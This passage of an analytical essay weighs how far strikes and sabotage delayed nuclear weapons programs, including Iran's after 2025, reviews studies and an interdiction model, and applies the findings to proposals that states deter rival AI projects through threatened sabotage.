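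The loss of inspections may have undone much of what the strikes achieved. Before the strikes, Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb, and inspectors would probably have noticed missing uranium within days, leaving other governments nearly all of that time to respond. After the strikes, Iran needed nine months to a year. If it could hide the first six months of work, other governments would have three to six months of warning, the same as before. Foreign spies might notice much sooner, since the killings of June 2025 showed how well Israel knew the program. But governments would be relying on intelligence alone, and intelligence on Iran has often been wrong or incomplete.

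Iran blames the attackers for inspectors' loss of access. It told the IAEA in November that talks about monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening further attacks, and accused the two governments of using inspectors' findings as legal cover for bombing. Iran may sincerely fear that inspectors would reveal targets, but refusing them also helps if it wants other governments to be unsure what it has.

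### Whether Iran wants a bomb

No public evidence shows that Iran had decided to build a weapon before either war. Grossi said in June 2025 that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. In 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee in writing that Iran had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program after the American strikes. This comes from *Sort Of Run Out Of Options* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, but her statement is more credible because it went against the president's case for war.

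If Gabbard was right, the long halt in enrichment is partly Iran's choice. Grossi thought in 2025 that Iran could restart within months, and more than a year later it apparently had not. The damage may have been worse than he believed, or Iran may have expected any new plant to be bombed too. In the second case, the threat of further strikes caused some of the delay, and Iran could resume enrichment if that threat ended.

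The attacks may also have made Iran want a bomb more. They killed Khamenei, who had long said that Islam forbade nuclear weapons. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for building a weapon may be growing. In June 2025 Iran's parliament drafted a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which Iran had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, but it passed the law against inspections instead. In November 2026 Iran still denied wanting a bomb and told the IAEA that it remained committed to inspections once conditions allowed.

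Iraq's case shows the risk of judging the strikes this early, because Saddam Hussein started his secret program within months of the strike on Osirak and inspectors found it only ten years later. Unlike Iraq, Iran already had the means to build a bomb and had chosen for years not to, so a decision to build one would matter more than Saddam's did and would show up sooner, perhaps as a nuclear test.

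### What the June 2025 strikes cost

Neither the United States nor Israel has published a full cost for June 2025, so any estimate relies on assumptions. The American strikes cost between $130 million and $440 million if the fourteen large bombs cost $4 million to $20 million each, about 25 to 30 cruise missiles cost $2 million each, and 125 aircraft flew for ten hours at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Israel paid much more because it bombed for twelve days while defending its cities against missiles. Its cost might be $3 billion to $7 billion, including damage at home, which would bring the total to about $3 billion to $7.5 billion.

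Replacing 22,000 centrifuges at $20,000 to $40,000 each would cost $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion. Rebuilding everything, including the underground halls, laboratories and the plants at Isfahan, might cost $1 billion to $3 billion. The destruction-to-construction ratio for the whole war is therefore between 1 and 7.5. If the American strikes did half of the damage, their ratio is only 0.1 to 0.9, but this understates their cost because the bombers arrived after Israel had spent nine days destroying Iran's air defenses.

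Enrichment output allows a rough comparison between the strikes and sabotage. This comparison assumes that Iran enriched nothing in the 17 months between the first attack and the middle of November 2026.

| Attack | Attackers' cost, $ million | Enrichment output lost, months | Cost per month, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 5–1,000 | 0–5 | At least 1 |
| Power failure at Natanz, 2021 | 30 (assumed) | 1–2 | 15–30 |
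| Twelve-day war, 2025 (strike) | 3,000–7,500 | 17 so far | 180–440 |

The strikes stopped enrichment for far longer than any known sabotage, but each month of lost enrichment cost 6 to 29 times as much as after the 2021 explosion. The gap could be larger, because the second war or Iran's own caution accounts for some of the 17 months. It could also shrink, because the lost output will keep growing until Iran resumes enrichment. Repeating the sabotage could not simply have achieved the same delay for less money, because Iran replaced its broken centrifuges within months in 2021 and would have guarded against a second explosion of the same kind.

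The delay to a first bomb was shorter. The intelligence estimates imply about six months, which puts the cost of the twelve-day war at $0.5 billion to $1.25 billion per month of delay. With the Pentagon's estimate of one to two years, the cost falls to between $125 million and $625 million per month.

### What the 2026 war cost

A Pentagon official told the Senate that the second war had cost the American military $48.3 billion by November 13, according to The Korea Times' *Iran war costs surpass $48 bil. as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026). The official estimate in July was $37.5 billion. The Vanguard USA's *Iran war cost reaches $47.1 billion, CENTCOM estimate shows* (2026) breaks down the $47.1 billion total as of October 16.

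| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Replacing munitions | About 29 |
| Operations | 11.9 |
| Lost equipment | 6 |

The weapons most in demand were interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles and can cost several million dollars each, so a good part of the money went to protection against Iran's retaliation. Officially, 21 Americans died and 865 were wounded, though a few of the deaths were not directly connected with the fighting.

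The total leaves out Israel's spending and the damage to American bases in eight countries, where Iran hit hundreds of buildings. One attack on the Navy's headquarters in Bahrain did at least $400 million of damage. The blockade costs about $32.5 million a day, or roughly $1 billion a month, which is more than Iran's nuclear program cost in two years by Malone's average of $440 million a year.

At the same rate, Iran would have spent about $11 billion on its nuclear program over 25 years, and the American military bill for 2026 is more than four times that. But Slayton, who included the oil revenue that Iran gave up, valued the program at around $10 billion a year, or $200 billion over 20 years. The war's cost is about a quarter of that total.

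Only part of the war's cost should be attributed to stopping the nuclear program. Vance wrote in March that preventing an Iranian bomb was "the goal of this operation", but the attackers also wanted to destroy missiles and bring down the regime. Counting 2 percent of the American cost gives about $1 billion. As of May, American intelligence saw no added delay in the time Iran would need to build a bomb, so on that measure a cost per month of delay can't be calculated, whatever share is used. Rubio sees a benefit not counted in that estimate, because Iran has lost air defenses that it would need to protect a rush to a bomb. That should make another strike easier, at least against targets that bombs can reach, but Israeli officials worry that Iran is moving its nuclear sites underground faster than before.

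The damage to the world economy is probably larger than the military bill. The April truce did not fully reopen the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels a day, so a price rise of $10 a barrel would cost buyers about $1 billion a day. In seven weeks, that would equal what the American military spent on the war up to November. Most of that money goes to other oil producers, so it is a loss for importing countries but not for the world as a whole. Ben-Yishai writes that Trump approved the attack without a prepared military response to a closure of the strait.

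## What studies of many programs find

No one knows when any of the programs discussed so far would have reached its goal if left undisturbed. Researchers can partly work around this by comparing many programs, because those that nobody attacked show how long such work usually takes. By these comparisons, attacks deserve at most modest credit for delays, and many programs run late even when no one attacks them.

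### Sixteen attacks on four programs

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) tried to collect every known attack on a nuclear program from 1941 to 2000, along with attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. They found that a state was more likely to attack if it thought its rival might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. On average, the risk of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not seem to deter attacks, though some governments did hold back for these reasons. India dropped plans to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials expected condemnation, according to Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

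In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) studied the effectiveness of 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 in which a state used force against facilities connected with a nuclear weapons program in order to delay a bomb. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important targets were.

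Sixteen attacks are less evidence than they seem. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria. The favorable finding rests on these two cases, and historians still dispute whether the attack on Iraq delayed a bomb at all. Many of the wartime attacks hit the same few places repeatedly. In Fuhrmann's survey, every attack on a state without nuclear weapons targeted the program of Germany, Iraq, Iran or Syria.

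The survey also mixes sabotage with strikes, since it includes the Norwegian commando raid and the sinking of the ferry *Hydro*. It does not mention the 1979 explosion at La Seyne or the killing of scientists, but it includes Iraq's raids in the 1980s on a power reactor that Iran was building at Bushehr. Fuhrmann describes those raids as part of a wider campaign against economic targets, so if they are among the 16 attacks, some of the wartime failures may not have been attempts to delay a bomb.

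In the 2011 article, the strikes that delayed a program came well before it was close to a bomb, which is also when international law gives the attacker the weakest case. Early attacks plausibly do more damage because the target has fewer facilities. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked, and no second one to fall back on. But the effect of an early attack is also the hardest to estimate, because analysts have little evidence of when a program with ten or twenty years still to run would have finished, or whether it would have finished at all. Some of the apparent advantage of striking early may come from overestimating what the target would have achieved.

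In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps expected a strike on Iran to achieve little, because Iran had spread out its plants, probably had some secret ones and depended little on foreign suppliers. They also thought it had the skilled people to rebuild "in relatively short order". They were right that attackers would not know about every plant, as the undeclared one at Isfahan shows. So far they seem to have overestimated how quickly Iran would rebuild, since it had apparently not resumed enrichment 17 months after the first strikes, although that may be partly Iran's choice.

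### Whether force backfires

*Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter 2006) reviewed preventive attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs and found that they generally failed to delay the spread of such weapons. Limited strikes did worst, while invasions meant to overthrow a government sometimes succeeded. The 2011 study's conclusion is only somewhat more favorable. Reiter published a year before Israel attacked Syria, so Osirak was the only one of the two peacetime strikes he could consider, and he thinks it failed. The Syrian strike and a more favorable reading of Osirak are enough to explain the difference between "generally unsuccessful" and the 2011 study's "modestly successful".

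*The Right Tool for the Job*, a working paper by Petrovics on the website of Ohio State University's Mershon Center, uses a much larger sample. It covers 1945 to 2012, and each observation is one country in one year. Petrovics recorded which of ten policies the country faced, such as sanctions, threats or offers of nuclear cooperation, and whether it then expanded or cut back its plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Petrovics concludes that coercion is the most likely to backfire and that lasting cooperation works best.

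The table converts some of the paper's results into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high with the policy as without it. Only the figures in bold are statistically significant.

| Policy the country faced | Odds of expanding | Odds of cutting back |
|---|---|---|
| Military force | **1.9** | **2.8** |
| Threats of force | 2.2 | 1.3 |
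| Sanctions over its nuclear program | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | 1.2 | **1.8** |

Military force is associated with expansion, as the paper says, but even more strongly with cutting back. The link with cutting back is partly automatic, because the measure counts plants, and a bombed plant lowers the count even if the country starts rebuilding it at once. There are too few threats in the data to support much of a conclusion. Countries faced a threat of this kind in only 26 of the 954 country-years and expanded after six of them. At the usual rate, about four expansions would have followed, and chance alone would produce six or more about one time in six.

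Two bigger problems make these results hard to apply to sabotage, which is not one of the ten policies studied. First, "military force" here means any military dispute in which the country was the target. Of the 954 country-years, 706 had one, so very few can have been attacks on nuclear plants. Second, the sample seems to include countries that already had the bomb. Petrovics records 140 expansions in the main sample but lists only 88 for all countries other than the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. If both counts use the same data, at least 52 of the expansions took place in those five countries. The closure of an old American enrichment plant would then have counted as rolling back a weapons program.

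Studies that compare cases of sabotage itself are rare and weaker. Gavin Reed, a US Marine officer, compared cases ranging from the American Civil War to Iran and North Korea in a student thesis, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Strategic Sabotage* (2020). He concluded that sabotage gets short-term results but cannot bring lasting success unless a government combines it with diplomacy, economic pressure or military force. His conclusion is plausible, but the thesis is not a reliable guide to individual cases, because he writes that saboteurs destroyed the Norwegian heavy-water plant after air raids had failed, when the sabotage came first.

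### Programs that stall by themselves

None of these studies measures how fast weapons programs move when nobody attacks them. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) comes closest. It counts what Hymans calls dedicated nuclear weapons projects and reports how long they took.

| Project began | Projects | Got a bomb | Failed | Undecided in 2012 | Average time to a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | About 7 years |
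| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 (Iran) | About 17 years |

Later programs were slower than early ones, even though the knowledge needed to build a bomb had spread widely. Hymans thinks the main reason was bad management. Most of the early programs belonged to states with professional bureaucracies, which left their scientists some freedom. Later ones mostly belonged to rulers who tried to motivate scientists with money and fear. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test. Libya bought everything that Khan's network had to sell, and inspectors later found much of it still in crates.

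Bad management is probably not the whole explanation. Later programs usually had to work in secret and get round export controls, which the first nuclear powers did not. Hymans replies that controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began. But as early as 1981, American officials claimed to have delayed Pakistan's enrichment by two years. Hymans also counts only "dedicated" programs, which evidently excludes Germany's wartime project, given up by the Army in 1942, and Sweden's, which never produced a bomb. Counting them would make the early record look less successful. Still, the gap between 7 and 17 years is large, and most of the later programs that succeeded suffered little or no sabotage, so later programs were very likely slower for reasons other than attacks.

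Every estimate of delay depends on how long the program would have taken without sabotage. Suppose saboteurs spend $10 million attacking a program in its sixth year, and the state gets its bomb in year 18. An analyst who thinks such programs take 7 years will credit the attack with 11 years of delay, at about $76,000 per month of delay. An analyst who assumes 17 years will credit the same attack with one year, at about $830,000 per month.

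Most official American and Israeli estimates from the 1990s predicted that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2000. When 2000 passed, the predicted date moved to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. The first of these shifts came before both Stuxnet and the faulty power equipment of 2006. Comparing a forecast from before Stuxnet with one from a few years later could therefore show a long delay even if the malware had broken nothing.

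Failed programs cause a worse error. Of the nine later programs whose outcome was known in 2012, six never produced a bomb. An attacker who picked one of the nine at random would have had a two in three chance of delaying a bomb that would never have existed. Attackers do not choose at random, and they presumably worry most about programs that are going well. But intelligence agencies overestimated Iran for twenty years, so they are not very good at identifying those programs.

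Still, outsiders can also rely too much on a program's incompetence. Hymans suggested that Iran might never build a bomb if other countries left its leaders to mismanage the work. By early 2025 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one in less than a week. It had not built a bomb, but by then the reason was more likely a political decision than an inability to run centrifuges.

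Hymans also argues that bombing and assassination help a badly run program by uniting scientists behind their leaders, and he thinks this happened in Iraq after 1981. If he is right, sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault could have the opposite effect. A ruler who does not know why his machines keep breaking may blame the engineers and bully them further. No one seems to have tested this, and doing so would be hard because the evidence would look just like mismanagement.

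### A model of attacker and builder

A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School instead calculated how much an attacker could delay a program if both sides planned as well as possible. Skroch set out the method in a 2004 master's thesis, *How to Optimally Interdict a Belligerent Project to Develop a Nuclear Weapon*, and Brown, Skroch and colleagues published a more developed version in 2009.

The attacker moves first and chooses which tasks to delay, within a budget. The builder sees what has happened and reschedules to finish as early as he can. He can spend extra money to speed up some tasks, or switch to another method of enriching uranium. The attacker knows this, so he chooses the tasks whose delay will most set back the builder's earliest possible finish. Mathematicians call this a max-min problem.

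In a simplified form that leaves out the choice of enrichment method, each task *i* has these quantities:

- x(i) is 1 if the attacker holds up the task and 0 if he doesn't.
- c(i) is what the hold-up costs him, and B is his budget.
- d(i) is the task's normal length, and h(i) is the time that a hold-up adds.
- y(i) is the time the builder saves by spending extra on the task, up to some limit. Each week saved costs him e(i), and his budget for this is E.
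- s(i) is the date when the task starts.

The task then takes L(i) = d(i) + h(i)x(i) − y(i), and if T is the date when the whole project finishes, the problem is:

max over x [ min over s and y of T ]

subject to

Σ c(i)x(i) ≤ B

Σ e(i)y(i) ≤ E

s(j) ≥ s(i) + L(i), whenever task *i* must finish before task *j* can start

T ≥ s(i) + L(i), for every task

The first two conditions are the budgets. The third keeps the tasks in order, and the fourth means the project is not finished until every task is.

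Attacking a task off the critical path can delay a project more than attacking one on it, although Brown and colleagues report that military planners usually assume an attacker should always choose a task on the path. In their small example, each task on the critical path takes four weeks, and an attack adds two. Another task, off the path, takes twelve weeks and has two weeks of slack, and an attack adds six. Attacking any critical task delays the project by two weeks, while attacking the long one delays it by four, because the slack absorbs two of the six added weeks.

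A real project has an enormous number of possible combinations. Skroch's program starts from the builder's best plan, tests an attack, calculates the builder's best response, then tests another attack that differs in at least one task. It keeps the most damaging attack it finds.

Skroch applied the method to an invented country that would finish its first weapon in 260 weeks if left alone. Two well-chosen attacks delayed the weapon to 340 weeks if the country did not adjust its plans, and to 324 weeks if it knew about the attacks in advance and planned around them. Even with full knowledge of the attacks and a switch to a different enrichment method, the country avoided only 16 of the 80 weeks of delay.

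More money did not always increase the delay an attacker could cause. When he could make only one attack, a larger budget helped only until he could afford to hit the most damaging target. Allowing a second attack increased the delay, but extra spending by the builder shortened the project whatever the attacker did. More generally, returns tend to fall because an attacker who plans well hits the best target first. Once he has held up one chain of tasks, another chain may set the finishing date, and delaying the first one further then achieves nothing.

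Returns to sabotage can also rise at first, when the builder has alternatives. Suppose that one enrichment method takes 100 weeks and another takes 110, and an attack adds 40 weeks to either. If only the first method is attacked, the builder switches to the second and loses 10 weeks. Attacking the second method as well raises the loss to 40 weeks, so the second attack adds three times as much delay as the first. A small budget may therefore achieve almost nothing against a program with several routes to the same goal, and a step that every route needs is an especially valuable target. Brown and colleagues found one such step, which was a weak point at every level of attack they tried.

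Brown and colleagues call their estimate of the delay conservative, because a real attacker could hold some attacks in reserve, watch how the builder responds and attack again. But other assumptions in the model favor the attacker: every attack succeeds and adds a known delay, and the attacker knows the builder's whole plan. In practice, finding out the plan may cost more than the attack, as it probably did with Stuxnet.

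The model's invented country is also far more competent than most real builders. It needs five years, while the successful programs that began after 1970 took 17 on average. A badly run program may be worse at rescheduling after an attack, which would lengthen the delay, but it may also have so many other problems that the damaged task would have been late anyway, which would shorten it. The model is therefore more useful for choosing between targets than for predicting how many months an attack will delay a program.

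### Which attacks get into the record

Governments choose which programs to attack, and their choices distort any comparison with the programs they left alone. Fuhrmann's survey includes six states whose programs other governments seriously considered attacking but did not. By his count, none of the six had nuclear weapons at the time. The table lists their programs alongside the four that governments did attack.

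| Program | Who considered or made an attack | Did it get nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| China | United States considered it, early 1960s | Yes |
| Israel | Egypt considered it, 1967 | Yes |
| South Africa | Soviet Union considered it, 1970s | Yes, later dismantled |
| Pakistan | India considered it, 1980s | Yes |
| India | Pakistan considered it, 1984 | Yes |
| North Korea | South Korea and United States considered it, 1990s | Yes |
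| Germany | Allies attacked, 1942–1944 | No |
| Iraq | Iran, Israel, United States and Britain attacked, 1980–1998 | No |
| Syria | Israel attacked, 2007 | No |
| Iran | Iraq attacked in the 1980s, Israel and the United States from 2025 | Not by November 2026 |

The programs that succeeded are exactly those that escaped attack. This does not show that attacks work perfectly, because some of the spared programs were already too advanced to stop and others were too dangerous to attack. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, ten years before Pakistan considered bombing it, and Israel was probably close to a bomb in 1967, if it did not already have one. American officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs into China, or using small nuclear weapons, but decided that an attack was too dangerous. Syria's only reactor, which was attacked before it was running, was a much easier target, and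 a country with just one reactor was also much less likely to get a bomb.

The type of government adds to the bias. Fuhrmann finds that every attack on a state without nuclear weapons was on a non-democracy, although many democracies also considered building a bomb or built one. If Hymans is right that authoritarian rulers tend to run such programs badly, attackers have attacked the programs most likely to be late. Comparing those programs with Britain's or France's would then exaggerate how much the attacks delayed them.

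Secrecy can make sabotage look either more or less effective than it is. The most successful sabotage is mistaken for bad luck, so the record must omit some successes, and some apparent mismanagement may be sabotage. Hidden sabotage is unlikely to explain much of the slowdown since 1970, because former insiders have described the mismanagement in Iraq in detail. The record probably omits even more failures, since neither side has much reason to talk about an operation that had no effect. The attacks that become famous are mostly those that officials wanted to boast about or that went wrong in public, as Stuxnet did when it spread.

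Counts of delays also leave out programs that never started. A government that saw what happened to Osirak may have decided not to build a reactor of its own, and Petrovics accepts that coercion may deter onlookers in this way. On the other hand, Sweden and several other countries gave up their weapons work without being attacked. If someone had bombed a Swedish laboratory in 1960, the attack would now seem to have ended a program that Sweden gave up anyway.

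Selection affects cost as well as delay. Suppose a one-year delay would cost $10 million for one program, $20 million for a second, and so on up to $100 million for a tenth. If governments attack only when the cost is $30 million or less, the attacks on record will average $20 million. The average for all ten programs is $55 million, so anyone who used the record to budget for an attack on a typical program would set aside little more than a third of the money needed.

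## How proposals to deter rival AI projects use these cases

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect governments to treat a rival's most advanced AI project much as they have treated a rival's bomb program. The best-known version of this idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the AI company Scale AI.

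Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might be able to overpower all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Each government would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it is already the default. They use "sabotage" loosely, for threats ranging from covert interference to open strikes.

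The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a state deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would instead attack first, to stop a rival's AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program a better comparison. If so, past attacks on weapons programs are a fairer test of the idea than the Cold War.

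### What the proposals take from history

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent for covert sabotage. Stuxnet shows that a state can damage machinery in a guarded plant in peacetime without starting a war. It is weaker evidence that such sabotage gains much time, because it delayed Iran's uranium stockpile by five months at most.

Stuxnet is also an odd precedent for deterrence. A threat deters only if the target knows about it, but the attackers apparently wanted Iran's engineers to blame themselves for the centrifuge failures. Once Iran learned of the sabotage, it went on enriching uranium. Iran's acceptance of limits on its nuclear program in 2015 is the closest any of these cases comes to successful deterrence, and sanctions explain it at least as well as sabotage does.

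The paper gives no figure for what an attack would cost. It relies on the "relative ease" of sabotage compared with hardening AI facilities, which it estimates would cost several hundred billion dollars and make construction take three to five times as long. The whole Stuxnet operation probably cost several times the damage it did, so it does not show that sabotage is cheap.

Still, destroying AI equipment could cost much less relative to its value than it did at Natanz, because the equipment is so expensive. Companies train AI models in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja say the most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Suppose an attack cost $1 billion, one of the highest estimates for Stuxnet, and ruined 11 percent of the equipment in a $10 billion data center. The destruction-to-construction ratio would be about 0.9, compared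 with 50 for Stuxnet at the same price, though a low ratio does not guarantee a long delay.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a similar regime called "Threat of Sabotage". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to agree to halt the most dangerous AI development. They write that there are "many historical examples" of states sabotaging rivals' military technology, and name the attacks on Iran, wartime Germany and North Korea.

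These examples show that states attempt sabotage, but not that it delays programs by much. The Norwegian raids very probably did not delay a German bomb, and ordinary faults explain North Korea's missile failures at least as well as sabotage does. Barnett and Scher are unsure whether such a regime would be stable, and they rate its risk of war as high. They ask whether states could keep sabotaging each other, since each attack uses up a method and prompts better defenses. They also ask whether states have sabotaged private companies, which matters because private firms do most American AI work. States have done so several times, with targets including Norsk Hydro and the firms that supplied Pakistan.

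### Critics and defenders

David Abecassis criticizes the analogy most directly in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and argues that sabotage would likewise delay an AI project without stopping it. AI hardware is spread over many sites, belongs to different organizations and varies in design, so operators could probably contain an attack before it reached most of the hardware.

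Either side can cite the 11 percent figure. It overstates Stuxnet's effect, because Iran's uranium output kept rising while the centrifuges were breaking. But the attackers seem to have limited the damage to stay hidden, and an attacker who didn't mind being discovered might break far more.

Abecassis adds that in the tabletop exercises he has seen, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never halted it. He calls this a limited sample. The results also depend on what the players and referees believed, which may be wrong.

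In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could rebuild a destroyed data center or move training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the data centers for the most advanced models are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for "months or years". In their view, MAIM only has to prevent superintelligence for some years, while states work out a more stable arrangement.

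Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND argue that a threat to wreck an AI project gives a state little reason to stop, because the state would lose the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection, leaving less for research. The Iranian case gives this some support, since searches and background checks slowed the recovery at Natanz in 2021.

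Oscar Delaney's later paper, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, it gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole deterrence argument holds. The six-month condition is demanding by historical standards, because no covert sabotage has clearly delayed a bomb by that long. But Delaney includes open strikes, even nuclear ones, so the record of sabotage alone does not show that his estimate is too high.

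The cases provide much less evidence about attacks between great powers. Most of the targets had no nuclear weapons, and the evidence that sabotage caused any delay is especially poor for the two that did, the Soviet Union and North Korea. Governments also feared the consequences of attacking several programs in countries that did not yet have a bomb, and decided against it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese or American leader who attacked the other country's AI project would therefore risk far more than Israel did in bombing Iraq.

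Subtler attacks would carry less risk, but Karl Mueller of RAND warns that they may also achieve less. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he writes that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. He adds that a state may try an attack that costs very little even when it will probably fail. Such attacks could therefore be common without causing much delay.

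### Many sites or one

The attacks that most delayed a program hit something it could not easily replace. Norway was Germany's only source of heavy water, and Syria had one reactor and could not build another. At Natanz, by contrast, Iran had thousands of similar centrifuges and many spares.

Data centers look more like Natanz. A company that loses one can use another, or divert computing power from its customers to training. It can also copy its models and software, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Abecassis notes that if sabotage spoils a training run, developers can go back to an earlier saved version and lose only the work done since.

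The supply of advanced chips is closer to the Norwegian case, because only a few factories can make them. That makes Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about supply stronger than their argument about data centers. But cutting off supply does not remove the chips a country already has, just as the bomb at the house of a Cora employee did not remove the equipment Pakistan had already received. An attacker may also depend on the same factories as its rival, so it could delay its own project.

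The number of targets may also grow. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for mutual deterrence over a race, predicts that better methods and hardware will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for further progress. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

For this reason, MAIM's supporters want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a major escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite, making the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it looks pointless. History suggests that states will usually protect their programs after an attack, as Germany and Iran did by moving factories underground, so a regime that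 depends on both sides staying vulnerable would probably need an agreement before the first serious attack.

### Knowing whether an attack worked

At Natanz, inspectors counted centrifuges and measured uranium every few months, yet estimates of Stuxnet's delay range from nothing to two years. Someone who sabotaged an AI project would have no such inspections to help measure the delay. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that even close tracking of chips and data centers could miss progress that comes from better algorithms. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less computing power than they expected.

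A state that can't see a rival's project clearly might attack a harmless one or leave a dangerous one alone. Even after an attack, it might not know whether it had delayed the researchers by three days or three months. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the threat to get inspections, but needs to see its rival's progress before it can make the threat precise. The Iranian case is also discouraging, because Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites after the 2025 strikes.

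### What three months is worth

A month of delay probably matters more in AI than it did in most weapons programs, because AI is improving quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can do, measured by the time a skilled person would need for them, doubles about every four months. The calculation below assumes that AI improves equally fast at other work.

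If a project loses D months of progress and task length doubles every four months, then:

doublings lost = D / 4

task length without the delay ÷ task length with it = 2^(D/4)

A three-month delay sets a project back by 3/4 of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.75). A project that would have been able to do 16-hour tasks by some date can then do tasks of only about nine and a half hours. The table applies the same formula to delays of the lengths found in earlier cases.

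| Months lost | Doublings lost | Task length without the delay ÷ with it | Earlier case with a similar figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.25–0.5 | 1.2–1.4 | Enrichment output lost after the Natanz power failure, 2021 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.7 | Stuxnet's delay to the uranium stockpile, near the middle of the range |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | Delivery of Iraq's reactor after the explosion at La Seyne |
| 17 | 4.25 | 19 | Halt in Iranian enrichment after the strikes of June 2025 |

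These figures assume all progress stops for the whole period, which is unlikely. Researchers who lose a data center can still improve their algorithms and run smaller experiments. If they progress at half speed for three months, they lose only 0.375 of a doubling, and the ratio falls to 1.3. If the attack hits one company and a competitor in the same country is a month behind, the country's best AI is at most a month late. Task length also does not measure military power, so a ratio of 1.7 does not mean the rival is 1.7 times as strong.

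The doubling time is also uncertain, especially outside cybersecurity. If it were seven months, a three-month delay would equal about 0.43 of a doubling, and the ratio would again be about 1.3.

### Close rivals

Three months made little difference to Israel and the United States when they attacked Natanz, because they were not racing Iran to build a bomb. Between close rivals, three months could decide who is ahead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, American systems can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as Chinese systems can. An attack that delayed the Americans by three months would halve their lead and reduce that factor to 1.7. A seven-month delay would put China a month ahead.

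Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could come to dominate the other, because the gap between them is small. A reply posted under their article defends MAIM by pointing out that a small gap in time can become a large gap in ability if progress speeds up, as it could if AI systems took over AI research. If the doubling time fell to one month, a three-month delay would amount to three doublings, a factor of eight.

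The same attack would then be worth much more late in the race than early. Barzashka made a similar point about the timing of Stuxnet. But waiting is risky. Abecassis fears the final phase could be too fast for a rival to notice and respond, although Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it lasts months or years, which would leave time to act. The nuclear cases also suggest that attacks do more damage early, when the target has fewer facilities.

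Even when a delay is valuable, the advantage it brings may not last. If the United States answered the attack by delaying China's project by three months, its lead would return to six months and both projects would finish later. An attack could also make the target try harder. Delaney expects the American government to take a more active role in AI if China attacks, and public money might let the companies recover the lost time. Iraq put more money and people into its nuclear program after Israel bombed its reactor.

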